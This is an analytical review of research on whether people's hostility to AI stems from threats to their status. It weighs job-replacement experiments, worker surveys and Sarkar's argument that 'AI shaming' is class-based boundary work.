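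*Do people prefer being replaced by a robot* (Boston University, 2019) describes the basic experiment. Participants read about a firm that had to cut costs and could replace its staff with either new employees or robots. The researchers randomly assigned them to imagine the scene as an observer or as one of the workers about to lose their jobs. *People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers* (Reynolds, 2019) reports that 67% of observers preferred human replacements, compared with 40% of those who imagined losing their own job. A later study in the series asked how sad, frustrated or angry people felt. Robots upset them more than human replacements did when someone else was losing the job, but less when they were losing their own.

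Granulo and colleagues support the explanation that people compare themselves with other people more than with machines. When a firm gives a worker's job to another person, it has judged that person better or cheaper. A robot is not a rival in the same way, so losing to one causes less self-threat, the researchers' term for damage to a person's sense of worth. But participants thought robots were worse for their economic future. The Rotterdam School of Management quoted the researchers as saying that people may see a robot's advantage as permanent, which would make their own skills obsolete.

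These findings bear on premise 3, the claim that perceived loss of standing produces anger. The robot was less upsetting, even though the imagined worker loses the job in either case and the robot is the bigger threat to future earnings. Something other than money outweighed the economic worry, and a blow to self-worth is a good candidate. The experiments support premise 3 on the general point that comparison with others can make a loss hurt more.

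These findings give much less support to premise 3 as an account of hostility toward AI. If losing a job to a machine hurts people's self-worth less than losing it to another person, then AI should produce less of this anger per lost job than outsourcing or a younger colleague would. Christoph Fuchs similarly speculated that employee representatives might resist automation less strongly than outsourcing, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the status-threat explanation were right.

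Granulo and colleagues found that self-threat was also lower when participants imagined that the new employee relied on technology such as AI. This is a close test of the objection that workers will lose their standing to other people who use AI rather than to AI itself. An illustrator who loses a commission to someone with an image generator can tell herself that the tool won it. She may still despise that person, but her anger then looks more like contempt for a cheat than the pain of losing to a better artist.

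The observers felt worse about robots when somebody else's job was at stake, though they had no standing of their own to lose. Most people who argue about AI are also observers of most of the jobs they argue about. Their anger therefore needs an explanation other than a threat to their own standing, such as sympathy with the workers, concern for society as a whole or dislike of the firm.

This result has several limits. Self-threat concerns how people see themselves, while status depends on how others see them. The two usually go together, but a person can be ashamed of a failure nobody else noticed. The emotional measure also combined anger with sadness and frustration, so it did not isolate hostility. Most participants only imagined a loss, although the effects were the same among people who had recently become unemployed. All the losses, real or imagined, were of jobs. The translator with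 a salary for life keeps working and can see other people's opinion of her fall every day, and these experiments do not show how she would react.

The findings also date from 2019, three years before ChatGPT, when "robot" probably suggested a machine in a warehouse. Workers may find it easier to compare themselves with a system that writes and converses. Stefano Puntoni, one of the three researchers, has since written *GenAI and the psychology of work* with Hermann and Morewedge. They argue that generative AI imitates cognitive, creative and interpersonal abilities that people considered human, and that it can frustrate workers' need to feel competent, to act freely and to connect with others. Generative AI could therefore hurt self-worth more than the 2019 experiments found, though the paper doesn't measure that effect.

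Later experiments still show that losing a job to a machine feels different from losing it to a person. ScienceBlog's *AI Job Losses Trigger Different Spending Than Human Layoffs* described a study in which replacement by AI threatened people's sense of control, while replacement by other people threatened their sense of belonging, and neither is quite a loss of rank. In other experiments, people adapted to the threat. PsyPost's *Fears about AI push workers to embrace creativity over coding* reported that people who had read about automation emphasized their creative skills more in a mock cover letter than people who had read about competition from foreign workers. Turning to abilities they thought machines lacked is a sensible way to protect an income, and it also protects a belief in human uniqueness.

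### Humans as a group under threat

Psychologists who study that belief usually start from intergroup threat theory, which Walter Stephan and Cookie Stephan developed to explain hostility between groups. The theory distinguishes realistic threats to a group's safety, jobs and resources from symbolic threats to its values, beliefs and identity. For example, a Dutch resident might see immigrants as a realistic threat to his job or as a symbolic threat to what it means to be Dutch.

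The theory applies to machines only if people treat them as something like a rival group. Gabbiadini, Manfredi and colleagues (2026) defend this assumption in *When the Source Is Artificial* with research in which people followed social rules with computers that had humanlike features. They add that people tend to rate AI as highly competent but are unsure whether it has good intentions toward them. People often envy human groups they see this way and are wary of them.

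Realistic threat corresponds roughly to material interest plus physical danger, and symbolic threat from a machine corresponds to human uniqueness threat. Individual status doesn't clearly fit in either category. A lawyer who fears that her partners will stop consulting her is not worried about what makes humans special, and she may not be worried about her salary. Some researchers mention status under symbolic threat, but they usually ask about humanity. Studies in this tradition are therefore good evidence that human uniqueness threat exists, but they are rather weak evidence about status threat.

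In an early experiment with robots, *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat* (Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and Livingstone, 2016), people watched videos of either an android, which looks very much like a person, or a humanoid robot, which has a human shape but is plainly a machine. The android seemed significantly more threatening than the humanoid among people who heard that the robots could outperform humans on physical and mental tasks, but not among those who heard nothing about how the robots compared with humans. We would expect this if people were defending the boundary between humans and machines, since they don't usually mind being outperformed by machines that look nothing like them, such as cranes.

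*Can we control it?* (Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2017) found that people who perceived robots as autonomous saw them as a threat to human safety and resources, and also to human identity and uniqueness. An autonomous machine raises both kinds of threat because it can do a job without supervision and has a quality that people associate with persons. The experiment shows that people feel threatened by autonomy, but it can't show that fear for human uniqueness works independently of fear for jobs.

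Gabbiadini and colleagues came closer to separating them. Earlier work by the same group had found that text, images and music caused more negative emotion when AI had made them than when people had. Their 2026 study used a nine-second video of a basketball going through a hoop. Some participants saw the same flawless clip, but the researchers told half of them that OpenAI's video generator Sora had made it and half that a professional had. Other participants saw a flawed video, either an AI clip in which the ball passed impossibly through the rim or a shaky, pixelated clip by a human. The analysis covered 138 people, nearly all of them Italian and 79% of them women.

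The researchers measured the size of each effect with partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in answers associated with the label after controlling for the other variables. All scales ran from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | AI label | Human label | Partial eta squared | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative emotions | 2.65 | 1.88 | 0.160 | Yes |
| Threat to human identity | 4.20 | 3.53 | 0.047 | Yes |
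| Realistic threat | not given | not given | 0.010 | No |
| Anxiety about interacting with AI | not given | not given | 0.018 | No |
| Intention to use AI | not given | not given | 0.003 | No |

The label had a large effect on emotion and a modest effect on identity threat, of about half a standard deviation. Errors in the video made no reliable difference to any outcome. This counts against the idea that a machine's mistakes reassure people about human superiority, though a ball passing through a rim is a fairly trivial mistake, and a study of this size could easily miss a small effect.

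The AI label raised the threat to human identity without reliably raising the threat to jobs and resources, but this result may not separate the two threats any better than the robot experiments did. The two threat scales had a correlation of 0.80, and measurement error makes correlations look weaker than they are. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the scales' reliabilities, here 0.82 and 0.87, and gives about 0.95. People who scored high on one scale almost always scored high on the other, so participants may barely have distinguished the two threats. Only one of the label's effects was statistically significant, but it is risky to conclude from this that the label affected the two threats differently. The study needed to test the difference between the two effects directly.

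The researchers also excluded 37 of the 175 participants for misremembering whether a human or an AI had made the video. If people who felt strongly about AI were more likely to remember the label, these exclusions would exaggerate the effect.

Even if the result holds up, it concerns unease more than hostility. Anger was one of several feelings in the emotion score, and the AI group's average was low, at 2.65 out of 7. Threat to human identity did not predict intentions to use AI once the analysis accounted for anxiety. The only reliable path from the AI label to lower intentions ran through negative emotion and then anxiety about dealing with AI. Because the researchers measured these responses at the same time, they could not establish which came first.

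The people who watched the nine seconds of basketball had no obvious stake in it, and the threat questions were not about their personal circumstances. A typical realistic-threat item was the statement that AI was causing more job losses "for humans", and a typical identity-threat item was that AI was threatening human uniqueness. Someone could agree strongly with both while feeling secure about their own salary and reputation. A high score for realistic threat may therefore reflect sociotropic concern, meaning concern for society as a whole, as much as material self-interest.

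The study also gives slight evidence against Turing's expectation that the wish to keep humanity superior would be strong in intellectual people. More educated participants reported less threat to human identity (a correlation of -0.26) and less realistic threat (-0.30). But education is a crude measure of how much someone values thinking, and the evidence comes from one small Italian sample.

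## What surveys and experiments with workers show

If premises 1 and 2 are true, people whose standing depends on skills that AI can perform should be more negative about AI than other people. Researchers can check this roughly by comparing people in jobs with high and low occupational exposure, which is the share of a job's tasks that AI can do or people expect it to do. They can also ask workers whether they expect AI to take their job, and what they get from working besides money. The studies below test premises 1 and 2 better than premise 3, because they measure worries, votes and expectations but rarely anger.

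### Workers who want status

Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, studied which workers care about status and whether they react to AI differently from others. The polling organisation More in Common surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Denmark, India, the United Kingdom and the United States in June and July 2026. Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works, supported the survey. The Indian sample was online and mostly urban and educated, so it is the least representative of the four.

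Workers rated the importance of nine job features, such as salary and the chance to meet people. Jacobs combined eight of the ratings into four scores and sorted the workers into profiles by their highest score. Workers also reported what guaranteed income they would need to quit voluntarily. The offers rose from 60% to 120% of their current salary in ten-point steps, with benefits preserved.

| Profile | What these workers rate highest | Share of workers | Median income needed to quit | Refused even 120% |
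|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | Pay and benefits | 26% | 80% of salary | 14% |
| Intrinsic | Purpose, learning, contributing to society | 33% | 90% of salary | 23% |
| Community | Belonging and meeting people | 23% | 80% of salary | 17% |
| Status-driven | Social status or recognition from others | 17% | 70% of salary | 17% |

The shares cover the 6,224 workers with a clear profile. The 17% who work mainly for recognition were identified by a single question, which some people may be reluctant to answer honestly, and the figure also depends on how Jacobs handled ties. Nearly a third of these workers had two or three scores tied for the highest, and Jacobs put them in the profile for which such a high score was rarest. A worker who called both pay and status "very important" therefore counts as status-driven. The status-driven share ranges from about 10% in the United Kingdom and the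 United States to 22% in Denmark and 27% in India.

The profile also measures how much status people want from work, which may differ from how much they have. Low earners were as likely as high earners to be status-driven, at 19% each. A status-driven waiter may have much less status to lose to AI than a surgeon who says she works for her patients.

The status-driven workers asked for the least money to quit. Of those who accepted any offer, at least half took the first one, at 60% of their salary. Jacobs had predicted the opposite, on the grounds that money can't replace the recognition people lose when they leave a job. But the model behind the prediction allows for this result. If status is the only thing besides money that a worker cares about, the income at which she would just be willing to quit is

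$$T^* = M + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\,(S_W - S_{NW})$$

where *M* is her salary, *S_W* is the standing her job gives her, *S_NW* is the standing she could get without it, and *β/α* is how much she cares about standing compared with money. If she thinks she could get more respect elsewhere, the difference in brackets is negative and she will quit for less than her salary. The more she cares about respect, the less she will ask for.

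The workers' plans partly support this explanation. Among status-driven workers, 55% said they would look for paid work or start a business if they were made redundant but had a basic income, compared with 39% of pay-motivated workers, who mostly chose leisure. Status-driven workers were also the most confident of finding another job as good as their own, and confident workers generally asked for less. But after Jacobs adjusted for age, income and other characteristics, the intrinsic and community groups were almost as keen to keep earning as the status-driven group, so these plans can't be the whole explanation.

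The gap between status-driven and pay-motivated workers is also uncertain. Among people who named a price, status-driven workers asked for about two percentage points less than pay-motivated workers, after adjustment, but that comparison leaves out everyone who refused all the offers. In the estimates that included them, the gap was between 0.7 and 1.4 points and might have been due to chance. The gap between status-driven and intrinsically motivated workers was still 6 points or more. The safer conclusion is that people who want status are less attached to their present job than people who find the work meaningful.

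For premise 1, this suggests that people can lose a job without losing the standing they hope for. A loss of standing could still hurt them. A worker who accepts the offer leaves by choice and with money, and she can tell her friends so. Nobody in this survey had to imagine being the translator who has a salary for life but stays at her desk while a program outperforms her.

### Who expects AI to do harm

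In Jacobs' survey, 40% of white-collar workers thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would replace their job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. This fits research on which tasks AI can do, so people in exposed jobs do seem to have noticed their exposure. The result gives some support to premise 2, although the survey question was about jobs and didn't cover respect.

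Jacobs measured attitudes to AI mainly with a question about how it would affect the country's politics over the next decade, with answers from "very positive" to "very negative". Among people with the same expectations about their own job and similar income and education, white-collar and manual workers gave the same answers on average. If exposure made people negative about AI, white-collar workers should have been more negative.

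Of the four profiles, pay-motivated workers were the most negative about politics and the most anxious about AI's effects on society in general, including the economy and the number of jobs. Status-driven workers were the least negative about politics. They worried more than pay-motivated workers about their own jobs but less about society. The difference in views about politics appeared in low-, middle- and high-income households, so it isn't just a difference between rich and poor.

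In seven of nine broad occupational groups, Jacobs found that people who thought AI was more likely to replace them were less pessimistic about its effect on politics. Higher scores on the two questions mean that someone thinks replacement is more likely and expects a worse effect on politics, so this relationship is negative. Each standard deviation increase in the perceived likelihood of replacement was associated with a politics score that was lower by 0.28 standard deviations among managers, 0.26 among craft and trades workers, and 0.24 among professionals. Jacobs found no reliable relationship among clerical workers or skilled agricultural workers.

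Managers and professionals probably depend on skill for their standing more than most people do, so this is nearly the opposite of what we would expect from premises 1 and 2. The relationship was also strongest among workers with the status-driven profile.

| Profile | Average pessimism about AI and politics | Change when own replacement seems likelier | Change when harm to jobs in own industry seems likelier |
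|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | +0.19 | −0.08 | +0.41 |
| Intrinsic | −0.02 | −0.19 | +0.54 |
| Community | −0.03 | −0.22 | +0.51 |
| Status-driven | −0.16 | −0.30 | +0.48 |

All the figures are in standard deviations, and the changes are for a rise of one standard deviation in what people expect.

Researchers can't assume that workers who expect AI to replace their job feel threatened by it. Among workers who expected this, 54% of the status-driven thought AI would be good for the availability of work in their industry, compared with 23% of the pay-motivated. Some may expect to move on to better work. Others may use AI a lot, and so have both seen how much of their job it can do and found reasons to like it.

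Jacobs therefore tried a second measure, asking whether people expected AI to harm the quality and number of jobs in their industry. In every profile, people who expected such harm were far more pessimistic about AI and politics. Pessimism rose more steeply with expected harm in the three groups with non-monetary motives than among pay-motivated workers. Jacobs takes this as potential evidence that people react more strongly when they stand to lose something besides money.

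Jacobs' estimates are weak evidence for status in particular. Status-driven workers start out so much less pessimistic than pay-motivated workers that they would become more pessimistic only if they expected harm to their industry about four standard deviations worse than average, which is probably off the end of the five-point scale. Intrinsically motivated workers become more pessimistic than pay-motivated workers at about half a standard deviation, and community-minded workers at a little under one. The people who become the most negative when they expect harm are those who value the work itself or the company of their colleagues. A cabinetmaker could lose the pleasure of making cabinets without losing anyone's admiration, so this isn't a loss of status.

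The industry questions and the politics question also came from the same set of ratings, so someone who tends to mark everything "very negative" will seem to connect the two. Jacobs argues that this can't explain why the profiles differ, but the differences were less clear on separate questions in the British part of the survey. Workers who expected harm to their industry were more likely to believe that the system is rigged in favour of the rich and powerful. The relationship was steepest among status-driven workers, but there were too few of them to be confident that they differed from the rest. On the question that came closest to measuring anger, about "burning down" broken political institutions, expecting harm from AI made no difference to status-driven workers' answers.

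British white-collar workers who expected AI to replace them also tended to favour redistribution more, while manual workers with the same expectation did not. That looks more like a wish for insurance against lost income than like wounded pride. But Jacobs surveyed each person only once, so in all these relationships the causation could run in either direction, or the pattern could reflect a general pessimism that affected people's answers.

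### Losing rank at work

Few surveys directly measure whether people think AI will lower their standing. Reich, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) measured this among 2,257 employees of a single organisation in *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption*. They measured loss of status or position separately from loss of skills and expertise, loss of control over one's work, and changes to the work itself, and scored each threat from 1 to 5.

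On average, employees did not expect to lose status. The score for this threat was 2.31 among analysts, 2.27 among consultants, 2.13 among managers and 1.84 among directors, all below the midpoint of 3. It was the lowest-scoring threat at every level. Employees were more concerned about losing the value of their expertise, with scores between 2.47 and 2.76. Apparently many of them could imagine their skills becoming less valuable without imagining a loss of status. Premise 1 assumes that the value of people's skills and their status are fairly strongly connected, but in this organisation the connection seems weak.

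The directors' low score poses a problem for the status-threat explanation, since they had the most rank to lose. But a director's standing may come from authority over other people and relationships with clients, which AI is not about to take over in the way it takes over an analyst's spreadsheets. If so, premise 1 would predict a low score. Low scores in general also call for caution, because an ambitious employee may not want to tell her organisation that software it has just bought makes her feel diminished.

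In Reich and colleagues' sample, employees who felt their status was threatened were slightly less likely to use AI and had used it for slightly less time, but neither difference was statistically significant. How varied people's work was and how much freedom they had in doing it were much better predictors of whether they used AI. People can use a tool every day and still hate it, so these findings are evidence about behaviour at work rather than hostility.

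*Inequality Inertia Projected* (2026) reports a vignette experiment in which 8,141 American participants read short descriptions of imaginary workers and judged how likely AI was to replace each one. The researchers varied the details of the descriptions. When two workers had the same occupation, participants thought the less educated one was at greater risk. The difference was largest among participants of high socio-economic status, those who thought society very unequal, and those with little exposure to AI.

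Most participants expected AI to leave the order of prestige unchanged, and the people near the top were the most convinced, which counts against the idea that the public sees AI as a leveller that will bring down the educated. This doesn't conflict with white-collar workers' greater expectation of being replaced, because the experiment compared people within an occupation. A lawyer can believe both that AI will take over much legal work and that it will replace lawyers with worse degrees first. The second belief would protect her from status threat even if it is false. However, the participants were judging the risk of replacement, and people can lose the respect that used to go with a job while still keeping the job.

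### Graduates who feel replaceable

The evidence most favourable to the status-threat explanation comes from graduates' votes. In *Technological vulnerability among the higher-educated*, Knotz (2025) analysed OECD survey data from 27 countries, covering 23,420 people who were working or intended to work. About a third thought it likely that a robot, software, an algorithm or AI would replace their job within five years. The share was roughly the same for graduates and non-graduates, although graduates had benefited from new technology for decades.

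Graduates who felt replaceable were about three percentage points more likely to support a populist right-wing party than graduates who didn't. Among people without a degree, there was no reliable difference, and support was if anything slightly lower among those who felt replaceable. Knotz adjusted for income, industry, age and several other characteristics. Graduates who felt replaceable also had different preferences about social policy, but these accounted for only a small part of the effect on their votes.

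Graduates may react more strongly because they have more social status to lose. Some political scientists explain support for the populist right similarly, as a response by people who feel their place in society slipping. But graduates also tend to have higher salaries to lose, and the survey measured neither status anxiety nor the authoritarian feelings that Knotz thinks are the most likely link. Voting for a populist party is also very different from being angry at AI, since these parties campaign mostly on other issues.

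The survey behind Knotz's result ended just before the release of ChatGPT, when many respondents were probably thinking of software and robots. In Jacobs' more recent data, workers who expected AI to replace them were no more likely to support right-wing or populist parties, in any profile. The relationship also did not differ reliably between white-collar and manual workers. Jacobs looked at fewer countries and grouped workers by occupation, while Knotz grouped them by education, so these findings do not directly refute Knotz's result, but they make it harder to extend to the present debate about AI.

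### Using AI and worrying about it

*Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*, a survey of over 1,500 American workers by the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a policy organisation, found that workers who didn't use AI were 18 percentage points more likely than users to see it as a threat to their own career, and 31 points more likely to see it as a threat to jobs in general. The reverse would be expected if seeing a machine do skilled work threatened people's standing, since users have seen this most closely.

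Workers who were dissatisfied with their career, who thought good jobs were hard to find or who thought America no longer valued hard work were also 9 to 15 points more likely to fear for their own career. EIG then divided the variation its model explained among three groups of predictors. Because the predictors overlap, each group's share depends on the order in which they are added to the model, so EIG averaged the results over every possible order. Pessimistic beliefs accounted for about 45% of the explained variation in worry about one's own career, AI use for 37 to 38%, and characteristics such as age, income and occupation for 16 to 17%. The total variation between people, including what the model doesn't explain, could be much larger.

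The belief about hard work may be a complaint about status for some people. But the statement respondents chose also said that too many people no longer take pride in their work, so someone could agree with it because she feels unappreciated or because she thinks her colleagues are lazy. Low earners were 8 to 9 points more likely than others to fear for their career, while education made no detectable difference. This fits material interest better than a loss of prestige among the highly trained. The threat question was about "career opportunities and/or job satisfaction", so it would have missed someone who feared only for her reputation.

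People who use AI may worry less about it because using it calms them, or because worried people avoid it. Researchers can test these explanations with an experiment in which they choose who uses AI. For *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia recruited 1,041 working-age adults in the United Kingdom who had ChatGPT accounts, though most seldom used them. In July 2023 the participants improved an email about a workplace dispute, judged which of two opposing texts was more persuasive, and answered questions about a complicated passage. The researchers encouraged about half of them, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the others not to.

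People in the ChatGPT group were no more likely to think that technology, or someone better with technology, would take their job. They were 5 to 8 points more likely to see AI as beneficial to themselves and in general, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some of its uses. In a plan they registered beforehand, the researchers had predicted that using AI would instead make people more afraid for their jobs and more negative about the technology.

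This is a fairly good test of whether contact with a capable machine is enough to make people feel threatened, at least briefly. Most participants did similar tasks at work, and the great majority of those who used ChatGPT found it useful, so they could easily have noticed that it could do part of their job. But the set-up favoured a positive reaction to AI, because ChatGPT was helping them and nobody was comparing them unfavourably with it. A copywriter may enjoy writing better emails with a chatbot but feel quite different if her manager uses it to replace her. All the participants had also chosen to open an account, and the chatbot they used in 2023 was far weaker than today's.

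Among participants without a university degree, the share who feared losing their job to someone with better technological skills rose from 6% to 14% when they used ChatGPT. Among graduates it fell from 11% to 8%, which could easily be due to chance. The result is relevant to premise 2 because fear of being outdone by another person is closer to status threat than fear of a machine is, and it grew among people with fewer credentials. However, the groups were small, and Haslberger and colleagues did not predict this difference.

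People may react less favourably when they watch AI do their own work. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Anelli and others in which workers watched videos of a language model performing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The videos affected support for restrictions on technology, such as a tax on automation or regulation of AI, but not support for ordinary redistribution. If the workers were thinking only of their income, we might expect them to want redistribution too. They may have wanted to protect their standing, but restrictions would also protect their wages, perhaps more reliably than benefits would.

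### Other people's jobs

In the EIG survey, 24% of workers thought AI was a threat to their career, while 42% thought it was a threat to the availability or quality of jobs. At least 18% therefore saw a danger to jobs in general but not to their own career. These workers may be showing sociotropic concern, but some of them may instead be overconfident, since people commonly rate their own prospects above everyone else's.

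Haslberger and colleagues think sociotropic concern explains another result of their experiment. People who used ChatGPT felt no less secure in their jobs, but they supported government training programmes more and placed themselves further to the left politically. The researchers suggest that using AI made people expect gains for themselves and disruption for others, and that they wanted the government to help those others. This is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after their original predictions about risk and attitudes had failed, and they did not ask participants directly whether they were thinking of other people. Participants might also have supported training because they had just found out how useful it would be to get better at using AI.

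In late 2024, Battiston and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to test what people want done about AI when they hear about its effects on the whole economy. In the group that received no extra information, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 24% expected it to increase them. Beliefs were slightly less pessimistic for high-skilled workers than for low-skilled ones, which fits poorly with an explanation in which the most skilled have the most to lose.

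The other participants read a fictional politician's statement about automation and AI. The politician promised higher productivity and new jobs in an optimistic version, warned of fewer jobs and worse working conditions in a pessimistic one, and combined the two messages in a balanced one. In the group that read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. People who had read the pessimistic statement were also 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses when they explained their answer in their own words. However, political statements about AI did not make people more willing to act, and overall made them less willing to sign a petition.

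Job losses clearly matter to people, but the experiment can't separate worry about one's own job from worry about everyone's. It was also unlikely to detect concerns about status, because none of the statements mentioned respect or prestige. The researchers used a language model to sort what people wrote into job losses, other arguments against AI, and arguments in favour of the market. If an illustrator had written that machines were making a mockery of her craft, the model would have put her response under "other" arguments, together with unrelated fears such as killer robots.

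Income inequality might connect status with worry about jobs in general. Shoss and Ciarlante (2022), in *Are Robots/AI Viewed as More of a Workforce Threat in Unequal Societies?*, reasoned that people in unequal countries have further to fall, so they watch for anything that might upset the social hierarchy. They used March 2017 interviews with 13,294 employed people in 28 European Union countries to measure how strongly people agreed that robots and AI steal jobs and will destroy more jobs than they create.

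Workers in more unequal countries saw more of a threat. The researchers measured inequality with the Gini index, which runs from 0, where every household has the same income, to 100, where one household has all the income. A country ten points higher scored about 0.3 points higher on a four-point threat scale. The relationship remained after adjusting for the country's wealth and for whether people thought a robot could do their own job. That makes it unlikely that workers in unequal countries were just more worried about their own jobs.

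Shoss and Ciarlante did not measure anxiety about status, however, so the idea that it explains why inequality matters remains an assumption. Inequality could also matter because losing a job can mean a bigger drop in income in an unequal country. Unequal countries may also differ in other ways, such as how generous their unemployment benefits are, and 28 countries are too few to adjust for many differences at once. The answers about social class also give the status-threat explanation little support. People who placed themselves in a higher class saw less of a threat from AI and robots, and this was as true in unequal countries as in equal ones. If people at the top were guarding their rank, we might expect them to be more worried in unequal countries, where they are further from the bottom.

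### The studies compared

The last column of the table gives the explanation that best fits each result. Only Reich and colleagues asked directly about losing status to AI, so results that favour income or sociotropic concern often come from studies that lacked a good measure of status.

| Study | Design | Main result | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobs | Survey of 8,234 adults in four countries, 2026 | Pay-motivated workers are the most negative and status-driven workers the least; people who value the work itself react most steeply to expected harm | Income, and the loss of meaningful work; little support for status |
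| Reich and colleagues | Survey of 2,257 employees of one organisation | Few expect to lose status, directors least of all; status threat does not reliably predict AI use | Against status, weakly |
| *Inequality Inertia Projected* | Vignette experiment with 8,141 Americans | People expect AI to replace the less educated first | Against status threat among the educated |
| Knotz | Survey of 23,420 people in 27 countries, 2022 | Graduates who feel replaceable lean more toward the populist right | Status or income |
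| EIG | Survey of over 1,500 American workers | 24% fear for their own career and 42% for jobs in general; beliefs and AI use predict worry best | Sociotropic concern, with some support for income |
| Haslberger and colleagues | Experiment with 1,041 British adults, 2023 | Using ChatGPT improves attitudes to AI and does not raise fear for one's job | Sociotropic concern, weakly |
| Battiston and colleagues | Experiment with 11,418 people in three countries, 2024 | Warnings about jobs raise demand for government action | Income or sociotropic concern; no test of status |
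| Shoss and Ciarlante | Survey of 13,294 workers in 28 countries, 2017 | People in unequal countries see more of a threat to jobs in general | Sociotropic concern, possibly with status behind it |

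## Shaming people who use AI

The surveys of workers leave premise 3, the claim that perceived loss of standing produces anger, mostly untested. AI shaming means treating people or their work as lesser because they used AI or are suspected of it. It is more direct evidence because it is hostile conduct toward particular people. If status threat causes it, the shamers should be people whose standing rests on a skill, and their targets should be people who use AI to win the same respect with less effort.

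### Sarkar's argument from class

*AI Could Have Written This* (Sarkar, 2025) makes the fullest case for this view. Advait Sarkar, a researcher in human-computer interaction, calls the remark in his title a "classist slur". He sorts AI shaming into six kinds, by whether the person used AI and whether the person or the work is being judged. The examples in the table are invented.

| Did the person use AI? | Judging the person | Judging the work |
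|---|---|---|
| Yes | Shaming: "You used AI, so you aren't a real writer" | Hard blaming: "This is dull because AI wrote it" |
| Nobody knows | Allegation: "I bet you used AI" | Soft blaming: "This is dull, so AI probably wrote it" |
| No | Slur: "You write like a chatbot" | Disparagement: "AI could have written this" |

Sarkar begins with the reasons people give for these judgements. They say that AI harms people by taking their jobs or using their work without permission, that its output is poor because it only predicts the next word, or that creativity requires humanity, struggle or expertise. He doesn't try to refute any of this and allows that it may all be true. But he thinks these reasons hide a deeper motive, of which the person doing the shaming may be unaware. His argument has four steps:

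1. Knowledge workers, such as lawyers, writers and academics, have a class identity based on income, education and occupation. They value it partly because it is hard to acquire.
2. Generative AI lets people without a privileged education do some of this work competently.
3. Knowledge workers therefore feel that their class is under threat, whatever they expect to happen to their own jobs.
4. They defend it by treating AI-assisted work as inferior, dishonest or not really work at all.

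The fourth step is an example of boundary work, in which members of a profession define who belongs and whose work is legitimate. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced the term in 1983 to describe how scientists distinguish science from non-science. Doing so helps them gain authority and career opportunities, deny both to people they consider pseudoscientists, and protect their research from political interference. Boundary work can be self-interested and still draw the boundary correctly. For example, astronomers benefit from keeping astrologers out of their departments, but they are also right that astrology is false.

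Sarkar argues that informal shaming turns into formal rules, such as exam boards and universities requiring students to submit only their own work. He compares these rules to sumptuary laws, which restricted what people of each rank could wear. Henry VIII of England, for example, banned anyone below the rank of knight from wearing crimson or blue velvet. A ruler needs such a law only once merchants can afford velvet. Similarly, professionals had little reason to police who wrote fluent prose when learning to write it took years of education.

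Sarkar relies on examples and other people's studies rather than his own data. In interviews with early-career game developers, artists talked about how generative AI would affect artists as a community, which he takes as a sign of class solidarity. It could equally be sociotropic concern or affection for their friends. The strongest resistance in those interviews came from artists with ethical concerns, such as copyright. Sarkar also cites research showing that highly trained occupations are more exposed to AI than dishwashing. That gives professionals a possible motive for shaming people who use AI, but it doesn't show that they act on it.

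His best evidence is about who is harmed by suspicion of AI use. AI-text detectors misclassified more than 60% of essays by non-native English speakers, compared with 5% of those by native speakers. In an experiment, participants suspected freelancers of using AI more often if their profiles suggested they were East Asian than if they seemed to be White Americans, and were less willing to hire anyone they suspected. We would expect these results if insiders were trying to keep outsiders out. But detectors can harm outsiders without any such motive. The participants also suspected men more often than women, which is hard to explain as the defence of a privileged group.

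Even if Sarkar is right about the motive for shaming, status is only part of it. His definition of class includes income, and he says shaming can help professionals protect theirs.

### Effort, authorship and quality

People also have ordinary reasons to mind when someone hides their use of AI. A widow takes a condolence letter as a sign that a friend thought about her husband, and she will feel deceived if she learns that a chatbot wrote it. A teacher reads an essay to find out what the student can do. Both readers rely on the text as evidence about the writer, and undisclosed AI use makes that evidence misleading. Shaming may be a crude way to enforce honesty about AI use.

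One of Sarkar's cases can be read this way. In 2024 a clothing company publicly accused an artist it had hired of using AI. After he proved he had made the work by hand, the company apologised, compensated him and said it was happier to pay him "knowing that he's legit". Sarkar takes this remark to imply that AI-assisted art is worthless. But a company that believes it is buying an artist's own drawing can object to receiving something else without wanting to keep anyone out of the profession. The accusation was still unjust and damaged the artist's reputation, which shows that even a norm of honesty can be enforced unfairly.

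Quality is another concern, because AI lets people produce text much faster than anyone can read it. An employee can generate a twenty-page report in a minute that takes each of her colleagues an hour to read, and they may resent this even if they are secure in their own status. "AI could have written this" can also be a rude but reasonable way to tell a human writer that her prose is generic.

If people shame AI users mainly to enforce honesty, they should mostly leave alone those who openly say they used AI. If they are protecting their class from outsiders, disclosure shouldn't help much, and competent AI-assisted work should bother them more than bad work, because only competent work lets outsiders join that class. Sarkar describes a case that a concern for honesty alone can't explain. An artist who openly used AI went to court to claim copyright in the result, and a critic complained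 that making AI art takes no talent, only a typed sentence.

That critic doesn't fit Sarkar's explanation well either. Sarkar writes that people who make such arguments are always those who can get by in the professional world without AI, but this man had no artistic standing to defend. He said he was "not a talented artist at all" and had barely improved after two years of art courses. He seems to have thought that people should earn admiration through effort. He may also have envied someone who skipped the effort that had helped him so little. Envy concerns status, but it isn't fear of losing it.

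Sarkar also cites research in which people accepted their own use of AI to write messages but wanted others to disclose theirs. This suggests that they care about honesty less than they claim, although people often break rules they sincerely want others to follow. For example, drivers speed through other neighbourhoods and complain about speeding in their own.

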